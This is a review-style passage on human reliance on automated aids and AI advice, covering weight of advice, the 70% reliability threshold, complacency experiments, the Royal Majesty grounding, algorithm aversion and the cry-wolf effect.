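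Incident reports have the same bias towards over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reported AI incidents for cases of over-reliance and found that these made up a sustained share of incidents over the past decade. But people who ignore good advice rarely find out that it was good, so they can't report the mistake.

Language models make scoring harder still, because an answer may be partly right or a matter of opinion. Most existing measures assume that the user accepts or rejects a single answer that is right or wrong. One could instead apply the checking rule to each statement in an answer. If 5% of the statements in a contract summary are wrong and checking one costs $4, it is worth checking any statement that would cost more than $80 if wrong. Someone must still estimate the losses, and the rule doesn't help with questions that may have no agreed right answer, such as whether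 to leave a partner.

### Combining two judgements

A person and an aid with different strengths can do better together than either does alone, so matching the better of the two is not necessarily the right target. In signal detection, if their errors are independent and the person can weigh the strength of the evidence from both, the best possible sensitivity for the pair is

d′(pair) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

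For example, a person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2 could reach 2.5 together. If real events make up half the cases and both kinds of error matter equally, the person alone would be right 77% of the time, the aid 84% and the ideal pair 89%.

People usually fall short of this. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants worked with and without an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The researchers compared the participants' performance with models that ranged from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient, and found it was close to that of the least efficient models. The participants were underusing the aid, but comparing their results only with unaided performance might have made the aid look like a success.

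Professionals can have the same difficulty. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with radiologists. Giving them AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

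When two sources tend to make the same mistakes, treating their errors as independent makes their agreement seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time and an AI 90% on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2% of cases, and an answer they agree on is right 97% of the time. But the same shadow on a scan may mislead both. If both are wrong in 8% of cases, an answer they agree on is right only 91% of the time.

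When the advice is a number, researchers can measure its influence as the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a ward manager expects 40 patients, sees a forecast of 60 and settles on 55, the weight on the forecast is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. (Raees and Papangelis print the formula for this fraction upside down.) Whether that weight is too high depends on how accurate the manager and the forecast are. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.8 when the forecast's typical error is half the manager's, and 0.2 when it is twice the manager's.

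### Do aids stop helping below 70%?

A widely cited estimate puts the lowest useful reliability at about 70%. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon made it in 2007 from 35 comparisons of people working with and without imperfect aids. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues explain the method in *Separation Management* (2012). Wickens and Dixon usually scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aids' reliability, and it crossed zero at 70%.

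Accounts of the estimate's precision conflict. One gives a standard error of 14 percentage points, which would imply a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 97%. Rein and colleagues give a 95% interval of 63% to 77%, which is 14 points wide.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules, because some of the original studies had no suitable comparison without the aid. They also replaced the scores with each difference measured in standard deviations, since a study with few participants can miss a large effect. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossover at 65%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. An aid's reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much it helped.

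Only two of the 12 studies found that aids made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover.

Some aids that were less than 70% reliable helped a great deal. In an artificial search task, an aid that was 67% reliable improved performance by about three standard deviations, probably because people could check its advice against the raw data. However, users could see the raw data in every study that met the inclusion rules, including those in which aids did harm. The people in the search task had nothing else to do, while those in the two studies where aids did harm were also flying a simulated aircraft or operating a drone. The crossover may therefore depend on how much time people have to look at the data.

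No single cut-off could suit every task, and the percentage depends on which cases one counts. Rein and colleagues assessed Conflict Probe, FAA software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above the 72% end of their interval when they counted a large number of harmless aircraft pairs for which the software had correctly given no alert, but below the 39% end when they left all such pairs out.

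An aid that could help may also do harm if people use it badly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports, in a review of earlier work, that people may keep depending on an aid when its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better ignoring it. With highly reliable aids, people do better than they would alone but worse than if they followed the aid completely.

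### Choosing an alarm's threshold for the pair

The checking rule also applies to alarms. Only 8% of alarms from the monitor described earlier were true, because the base rate was low. If ignoring a real event means a loss of 500 and answering an alarm means a loss of 4, each alarm is worth answering, because the expected loss from ignoring it is about 42. A nurse who ignores the monitor because 11 out of 12 alarms are false is therefore disusing it. When there is no alarm, the expected loss is only about 0.6, so a separate check isn't worthwhile.

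This calculation assumes that the nurse has time to answer every alarm. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed cockpits, automated factories and power plant control rooms as systems in which an automated monitor alerts a human one. According to Wickens and Colcombe, this analysis showed that the two together may outperform the person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. The alarm threshold that works best for the automated monitor alone may not be the best one for the two together.

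The four alarms from the simulated mine, which differ only in their thresholds, illustrate this. Suppose a team can answer only 600 alarms in the time it takes to make 10,000 checks, and can't tell which alarms are true before answering them.

| Hit rate | Total alarms | Real events the alarm detects | Real events the team reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1,576 | 91 | 35 |
| 85% | 1,075 | 85 | 47 |
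| 75% | 570 | 75 | 75 |
| 67% | 364 | 67 | 67 |

Given the costs above, the alarm with the 91% hit rate would be the cheapest of the four if staff were unlimited. It is the worst for this team because most of its true alarms go unanswered. The team reaches the most real events with the alarm that has the 75% hit rate.

A higher threshold isn't always better, though. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The pilots had an alert that was right for 75% of aircraft in both experiments. The basic version of the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and kept the cursor on target better. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that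 misses can be serious enough to justify more false alarms.

More than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course, so even the second alert was right 72% of the times it sounded. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false, and a lower threshold there could overwhelm the people who have to answer them.

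## Testing for misuse and complacency

Someone who monitors an automated system may have nothing to do for hours while it works. During that time, a careful operator and a complacent one look the same. A survey may not distinguish them either, because people can believe they are watching closely when they aren't. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to let the automation fail without warning and record who notices. For an aid that gives advice, the experimenter can similarly include some wrong advice and record who follows it.

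### Staging a failure

Suppose a water company wants to know whether its control-room operators would notice if the software that keeps tank pressures in range stopped correcting them. The operators first control the pressures by hand, alongside their usual work of taking calls and scheduling repairs. The experimenter occasionally makes the pressures drift out of range and records what share of the drifts the operators catch and how quickly. Then the software takes over the pressures while the operators continue their other work. The experimenter tells them that the software isn't perfect and that they are still responsible. Some time later, the software leaves a drift uncorrected. The drop in detection and the increase in delay, compared with manual work, show how much worse people are at supervising the job than at doing it.

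Operators need to keep doing their other work during the test, because people who only monitor catch almost every failure. A few sessions with monitoring as the only task are still useful for checking that the failures are visible. If operators miss them even then, the problem is probably the display.

Response delays are easy to misreport. If six of ten operators respond after 8 seconds on average and four never respond, reporting only that average makes the group look more alert than it is. A better measure is the median delay, with the four counted as slower than the time limit. The experimenter should also count responses to faults that don't exist, since an operator who pressed the button every few seconds would catch every real fault.

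### Constant and alternating reliability

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the best-known test of this kind. Twenty-four adults did three flight tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and moved fuel between tanks to keep the two main ones at a set level. They also watched four gauges for temperature and pressure, and pressed a key when a pointer moved too far off centre. After they had practised all three tasks by hand, automation took over monitoring the gauges.

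Sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments in each 10-minute block. When the automation detected one, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault corrected itself. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

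For one group, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for half of this group, and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The automation therefore missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block in both groups.

The team expected constant reliability to make people complacent. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and hold it more firmly if the device always behaves the same way.

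Participants completed 12 blocks over four sessions. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the alternating group caught significantly more of the automation's failures in every later block. Overall, the alternating group caught 82% of the failures and the constant group caught 33%, according to *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. At these rates, the people and the automation together would catch about 95% of malfunctions in the alternating group and 81% in the constant group. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges by hand.

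Reaction times did not depend on how the automation's reliability varied, so an experimenter who recorded only reaction times would have missed the effect.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant group improved but never reached the level of the alternating group.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported this work in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, along with a second experiment in which watching the gauges was the only task. Participants in the second experiment caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied, so the constant group's misses weren't due to failures being hard to see. Other work alone doesn't explain those misses either, because the alternating group had the same work and caught 82%. People missed most failures only when they had other work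 and the aid's reliability stayed constant.

Asking people afterwards what they noticed is a weaker test, because those who don't report a problem may have either missed it or seen it and forgotten. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, automation took over one of the three tasks and occasionally behaved oddly, for example by letting the target drift. Participants later reported 50% of these oddities in the target task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task.

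### More reliable automation and rarer failures

Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions per block caught about the same share of those misses as people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, but if the 24 participants were divided equally, each subgroup had only six people, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. (The 2010 review gives the lower level of reliability as 52%, but in the original report the automation detected 9 of 16 malfunctions, so the correct figure is 56.25%.)

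Bagheri and Jamieson used the same kind of task in 2004 and did find a difference. Their participants caught a smaller share of failures when reliability was constantly high than when it was constantly low.

Improving the automation can still reduce the share of malfunctions that go uncaught, even if users become less watchful. If an aid catches 99% of malfunctions and its user catches a third of the rest, about 0.7% go uncaught, compared with about 2.3% if the aid catches 87.5% and its user catches 82% of the rest. The better aid is more dangerous only when it stops working altogether, because the user must then catch every malfunction and is out of the habit of looking.

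Even the better automation in the 1992 experiment missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, far more often than most equipment in service fails. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the participants who also had the other flight tasks noticed, and failures late in the session were harder to catch than early ones. De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested drivers in a simulator where an automated highway system controlled the car. When the system failed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, only about half of the drivers took over.

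Staging only one failure per driver makes the test more realistic, but each driver then provides only one result. If 10 of 20 drivers take over, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 27% to 73%. Narrowing it to 10 points either side would take nearly 100 drivers. Staging more failures with the same 20 drivers wouldn't solve the problem, because people who have just seen a system fail will watch it more closely for a while.

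### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency as a shift of attention. Someone with several tasks attends less to the automated one because it seems to need the least attention. The target will drift away within seconds if nobody steers it, whereas the automation has handled the gauges so far. On this account, a person can be complacent about the automation without being lazy, because they may be working as hard as possible on everything else.

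The near-perfect detection in the single-task experiment supports this explanation. If laziness were the cause, detection should have been worse in that experiment, because people with only some gauges to watch had the best opportunity to stop paying attention. Inexperience doesn't explain the effect either. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that experienced air traffic controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict between aircraft without an aid than with one that failed to report it.

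One result fits less well with the idea that the constant group moved its attention from the gauges to the other two tasks. If it had, it should have done better at those tasks than the alternating group, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in either. Perhaps extra attention didn't visibly improve tasks that people already did well, or perhaps 24 people were too few to show an improvement. But the constant group may also have had attention to spare and not used it on the gauges.

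Recording where people look would be a more direct test, but not a conclusive one, because people can look straight at a display and read one part of it without taking in the rest.

### Is complacency a real cause?

Dekker and Hollnagel object in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is a folk label presented as an explanation. For example, an investigator might say that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, then cite the missed warning as evidence of their complacency. The explanation is circular, and no evidence could show it to be false.

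Researchers who defend the concept reply that they can define it by what people do and test it. In the 1992 experiment, for example, the team predicted which group would miss more failures and could have been wrong. This is a good answer when there is a comparison group, but it doesn't help an accident investigator, who usually has one crew and one outcome and needs other evidence of what the crew should have been doing.

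In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that calling someone complacent requires a standard for how often an ideal monitor would look. Missing a failure is weak evidence of complacency, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails.

In the gauge task, a missed malfunction lasted 10 seconds. If one glance is enough to spot a fault, a person who checks the gauges every T seconds, where T is more than 10, will catch 10/T of the faults. Checking every 12 seconds catches about 83%, and checking every 30 seconds catches 33%. These figures are close to those for the two groups. Checking every 30 seconds doesn't seem negligent, particularly since the experimenters had told participants to concentrate on something else.

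The value of glancing more often depends on how often the automation fails. Going from one glance every 30 seconds to one every 12 adds 30 glances to a 10-minute block. That catches about 3.5 more failures if the block has seven, but only one more if it has two. An ideal monitor might therefore look less often at the more reliable automation, and would then miss a larger share of its failures. Bagheri and Jamieson found this pattern, so their result could reflect sensible behaviour as well as complacency.

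This objection applies less to the comparison between the constant and alternating groups. Both groups had the same instructions and, on average, the same number of failures to catch. The alternating group caught far more of them and did not do measurably worse on the other tasks. The constant group could apparently have monitored much better with little or no loss on those tasks, even if nobody can say exactly how often they should have looked. Setting an absolute standard would require applying the checking rule to each glance, which means putting a figure on the harm from each missed fault.

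Other tasks have a clearer standard for how much checking is enough. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Confirming a diagnosis required looking at certain readings, and the researchers counted how many of these each person looked at before acting on the diagnosis. Someone who skips half of them has checked too little, even if the diagnosis is right.

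### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes what failed and which checks the officers skipped.

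The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. About 52 minutes after the ship left the pier, the cable to its GPS antenna began to come loose, and within another 20 minutes the satellite signal was gone for good. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. This method took no account of the wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west for the rest of the voyage. The ship ran aground about 33 and a half hours after the signal first failed. (The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours fits the time since departure.)

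The receiver chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" in small characters on its screen. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers normally sat, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. They had expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signals to send blank or frozen positions. The autopilot kept steering by the false position, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship exactly on course.

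The officers' experience of earlier GPS failures helped to mislead them. In those failures, the map had jumped about and an alarm had usually sounded. The alarm went off when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate were more than 200 metres apart. On this voyage, the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly even though both were wrong. The alarm therefore had a common-cause failure with the system it was meant to check.

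The hourly positions that the officers plotted on a paper chart had the same weakness, because they also came from the GPS receiver. When the captain came to the bridge, he looked at this chart and the radar map, and each seemed to confirm the other. The officers did have independent ways of checking, as the table shows.

| Check | What the officers did | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Letters on the GPS screen | Read the coordinates but missed the letters | The position was only an estimate |
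| Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land | Did not compare it systematically | A position many miles from the GPS one |
| Depth alarm | Left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of 3 | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |
| Buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes | Identified it by radar alone | Probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one |
| Second buoy in the lanes | Didn't find it, but told the captain they had | The ship was not in the lanes |
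| Radar | Used one set, on a 6-mile range | Nantucket, if set to 12 miles |

The evidence about Loran-C is inconsistent. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about one mile, but by then the GPS error was probably well over ten miles. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C was faulty and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

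In the last two hours, the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He had also told the captain that he had seen the second buoy. He later explained that he said this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have failed to pick the buoy up.

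The NTSB suggests that more than three years of good service may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source of position. Their estimate of the GPS receiver's reliability may have been accurate for a receiver with a working antenna, but they did not notice that the receiver's operating conditions had changed.

The NTSB included the officers' "overreliance" on automation in its finding of probable cause, along with inadequate training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Dekker's objection does not apply here, because the grounding is not the only evidence of overreliance. The company's written procedures required officers to call the captain if a navigation mark did not appear when expected. The second officer broke that rule before anything had gone visibly wrong, and it would have been a violation even if the ship had reached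 Boston safely. Moray and Inagaki's standard is also easy to meet in this case, because comparing two position displays once an hour would have taken very little effort.

One accident can't show how common this behaviour is. Other crews may have sailed for years without cross-checking and never been investigated.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

The second officer showed automation bias when he went by the map despite contradictory evidence from his own lookouts. Researchers distinguish between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the aid didn't prompt them. To test for errors of commission, an experimenter gives people some wrong advice and compares their answers with those of people who answered the same questions without advice.

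Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The team asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The team chose details that few people would have written about online, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. After the first experiment, they showed participants the model's recorded answers instead of querying it live.

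In the first two experiments, participants could choose whether to ask the AI. Without it, they declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. With it, they declined 6% and 3%. (These figures include blank and nonsense answers as well as "I don't know".)

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

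| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI led people to replace right answers, as well as "I don't know", with wrong ones. In the version of Experiment 3 without money, people working alone got 28 of every 100 questions right, declined 32 and got 40 wrong. With the AI, they got 11 right, declined 2 and got 87 wrong. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, 30 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. Some people must have abandoned answers they knew or could have guessed.

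The team measured confidence only in Experiment 2. Without money at stake, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with the AI. The first figure is close to the 28% that people working alone got right, although it includes ratings for questions they declined. The second is about 66 points above the 10% that people with the AI got right. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

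Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, but that the AI would weaken this effect. The AI did not weaken it significantly in any of the three experiments. Money had no significant effect on declining in Experiment 2, where the experimenters mentioned the payments only at the start. In Experiment 3, where they reminded participants of the payments before every question, money raised declining by 9 points without the AI and by 6 with it.

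Money made people more sceptical of the AI. In Experiment 3, they asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with the AI available rose from 11% to 16%. Money made no difference to people working alone. So at least some of the reliance was carelessness that people could correct when they had a reason to. Even so, under the payment rule, people with the AI would lose about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

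### Susceptibility and the everyday rate of misuse

These results show how people behave when an AI is wrong. They don't show how often people go wrong in everyday use, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong. With r again standing for reliability and w for the share of wrong advice that people accept,

share of questions on which people accept a wrong answer = (1 − r) × w

Experiments like these estimate w by keeping r close to zero. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time in an earlier study from the Wharton business school. If that rate also held for a 95% reliable assistant, people would accept wrong answers to 4% of their questions. On most of the other 96%, the advice would help them or do no harm.

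The film questions were also unusually hard for the model. Marcoccia and colleagues tried them on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often got all but the hardest question right. The team say they didn't aim to estimate the accuracy of AI assistants, and that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

They also argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the advice was usually wrong. That doesn't follow, because nobody had told the participants that the team had chosen the questions to defeat the AI. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so if participants expected the AI to be right about three times in four, as their confidence ratings suggest, they should have answered nearly every question. The experiments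 may therefore show a large reliability gap on this kind of question more than a change in how people decide whether they know enough to answer. The team list trust in the AI as one of several possible explanations and leave it to later work to choose between them.

Testing both good and bad advice gives a more balanced picture of a chatbot's effects. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced it by almost 30. If these effects stayed the same whatever the mix of advice, a chatbot would improve choices overall if it recommended the better fund more than about 60% of the time, and at 90% it would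 raise the share of good choices by about 15 points. Although participants were highly susceptible to bad advice, they would on average choose better with a chatbot that was usually right.

An organisation that wants to know its rate of misuse has to measure it in actual work. For the dictation program, a hospital could have a pharmacist compare a sample of signed orders with the recordings and count the wrong ones. At the ward's 10% error rate, 1,000 orders would contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate the share that doctors miss to within about 10 percentage points. If the program improved to 99%, the hospital would need 10,000 orders for the same precision. It could manage with fewer by planting extra errors and having the pharmacist intercept any that doctors signed. But planted errors also make the program less reliable for the doctors who use it, and if there are too many, the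 doctors will start to read more carefully than usual.

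## Testing for disuse

Staged failures can't reveal disuse, because someone who ignores an aid loses nothing when it fails. A test for disuse has to use tasks on which the aid is right more often than the user, and record whether the user still prefers their own judgement. The user also has to know that the aid is better. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the user underestimates the aid or is unwilling to use it.

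Suppose an airport wants to know whether its baggage screeners would accept help from a program that looks for weapons in X-ray images. Each screener and the program separately judge the same 200 images. The tester asks the screener to guess both scores, then reveals the true ones, say 160 right for the screener and 180 for the program. The screener then chooses whether to be paid for each of their own right answers or each of the program's on ten images to be drawn at random, and writes down why.

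Based on past scores, this screener can expect 8 right answers on their own and 9 from the program, so someone who wants the most money should choose the program. But after only 20 images, with scores of 16 and 18, a screener could reasonably attribute the difference to luck.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) lists three mistakes that can lead someone to the worse option. People may not realise they have a choice, may misjudge how well each option would do, or may knowingly choose the worse one. The airport's test offers an explicit choice and reveals the scores, so most remaining refusals should be deliberate. Screeners' earlier guesses show who had misjudged the options. A screener who guessed 185 for themselves and 170 for the program may only need to see the true scores.

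### The soldier-detection experiments

The airport's test follows the method that Dzindolet and colleagues used with students who looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. About half of the photographs contained a soldier, and each appeared for about three quarters of a second. In the experiments described earlier, the students answered before they saw the aid's answer, and 81% of those who learned that the aid had done far better still chose to be paid for their own decisions. In a related experiment by Moes and colleagues (1999), 67% ignored the aid even though they knew it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

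People behaved differently when the advice came first. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which 91 students judged 226 photographs, with or without an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. After each photograph, the aid displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The students then took as long as they liked to answer and rated their confidence. Their error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and this pattern did not depend on how reliable the aid was.

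The researchers calculated those error rates from the students' confidence ratings as well as their answers, so the rates are not simply the share of wrong answers. Roughly, if we pick one photograph with a soldier and one without at random, the error rate is the chance that a student thought the empty one more likely to contain a soldier.

Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people misuse advice shown first because it gives them a shortcut, and that disuse appears when the shortcut is gone. That may be right, but the two sets of experiments also measured different things. Students who saw the advice first could use it on every photograph, and the researchers counted their errors with a measure that even sensible users can fail, as explained earlier. Students who saw it afterwards could not use it, and made only a single choice at the end about photographs they had already judged. The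 same student might have followed the aid on most photographs and still preferred to be paid for their own work.

Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison indirect evidence. A direct test would randomly assign half the participants to see the advice before giving their first answer and the rest to see it afterward. Everyone could then give a final answer and choose whose answers would determine their pay.

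Still, the order may well matter, since people who answer before seeing advice may defend their answer. Most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for an answer first, so they may overstate how much disuse to expect from systems that show their advice immediately.

### Why people refuse a better aid

Refusing the aid cost the students very little. They earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each right answer on ten photographs, so a student who was right 80% of the time and turned down a 90% reliable aid gave up about 50 cents on average. Some may have been willing to give that up to be paid for their own work.

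The students' written reasons support this. In one experiment, 9 of 54 students who worked with a program (17%) and 24 of 55 who worked with a human aid (44%) said they had a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One student wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do." This is a reason not to take credit for someone else's answers. It doesn't apply to a screener whose passengers are safer if the program helps, so the payment test can overstate how much disuse would occur at work. A tester could reduce the problem by giving the money to charity.

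Some students had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did. Of these, 71% explained their choice by saying they would not earn more by relying on the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that these students wanted a feeling of control. Whatever their motive, the students were right about the earnings, and preferring oneself to an equally good aid is not disuse.

It isn't clear whether higher stakes would make people more willing to use a better aid. Dzindolet and colleagues' predictions seem to conflict. In their theory, people try harder when more depends on the result, so they hand less work to the aid. The researchers mention Gulf War soldiers who told interviewers they had turned off their automated systems. But the researchers also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments.

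Cornelius (2015), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, varied the stakes in a task that simulated soldiers' decisions about when to fire. Participants could earn 0, 3 or 6 credit points for correct decisions, and the number of points had no statistically significant effect. Participants who could take advice from a machine that was always right made fewer errors than those without it, so people don't always reject a better aid.

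Disuse is easy to identify when an aid makes no errors, because nobody who knows that the aid is perfect can do better by overruling it. Some of Cornelius's participants still chose wrongly about whether to rely on the machine. They spent longer on these choices than people without the machine spent on theirs, which suggests hesitation more than carelessness.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

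Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran similar tests on forecasting in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). They asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to be paid based on the accuracy of a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

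In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people who made numerical estimates moved them further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

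These findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues mostly compared two outside sources that people had not seen fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues found the aversion after people had watched the model make mistakes.

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, tested both conditions in one forecasting experiment. They found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. Participants also felt they had much more in common with the human advisers, despite having no relationship with them.

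People can react more sharply to a machine's mistakes than to a person's without disliking machines. Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to predict how many errors an aid would make on 200 photographs. On average, they predicted 14 for a program and 46 for a previous participant. If both then made 30 errors, the program would have done worse than expected and the person better, so people who revised their opinions sensibly would lower their estimate of the program and raise their estimate of the person.

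This explanation depends on people expecting machines to be nearly perfect, but *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, notes conflicting recent findings about whether they do. In its simulated medical X-ray task, participants believed they were getting support from an AI, an expert or a novice. Separating the expert from the novice is sensible because Dzindolet's students compared the program with another student. Someone who expects a program to beat a student may still expect a radiologist to beat the program.

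People may also be reluctant to take advice from anyone. In Merritt, Sinha and colleagues' *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They underused the advice from both. A test that offers only automated advice can't show whether people object to automation or would ignore a colleague too.

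The answer also depends on the definition of algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes it as "premature distrust of automated outputs." This is close to disuse and doesn't require comparing the algorithm with a human adviser. Under the narrower definition, in which people prefer a human to an equally good algorithm, Merritt's participants could disuse the aid without being averse to algorithms.

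Recent evidence on AI aids doesn't show a general aversion either. In the film-question experiments described earlier, people readily replaced their own answers with an AI's wrong ones. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight. The results may differ because the radiologists had training and information of their own, while many people in the film experiments had little idea of the answer. Logg's finding about professional forecasters fits this explanation. Over-reliance among students is therefore not a good reason to assume that a hospital's doctors will over-rely on an AI.

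### How people respond to false alarms

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing critical events. Most of the resulting alarms are false. People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms, a pattern called *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

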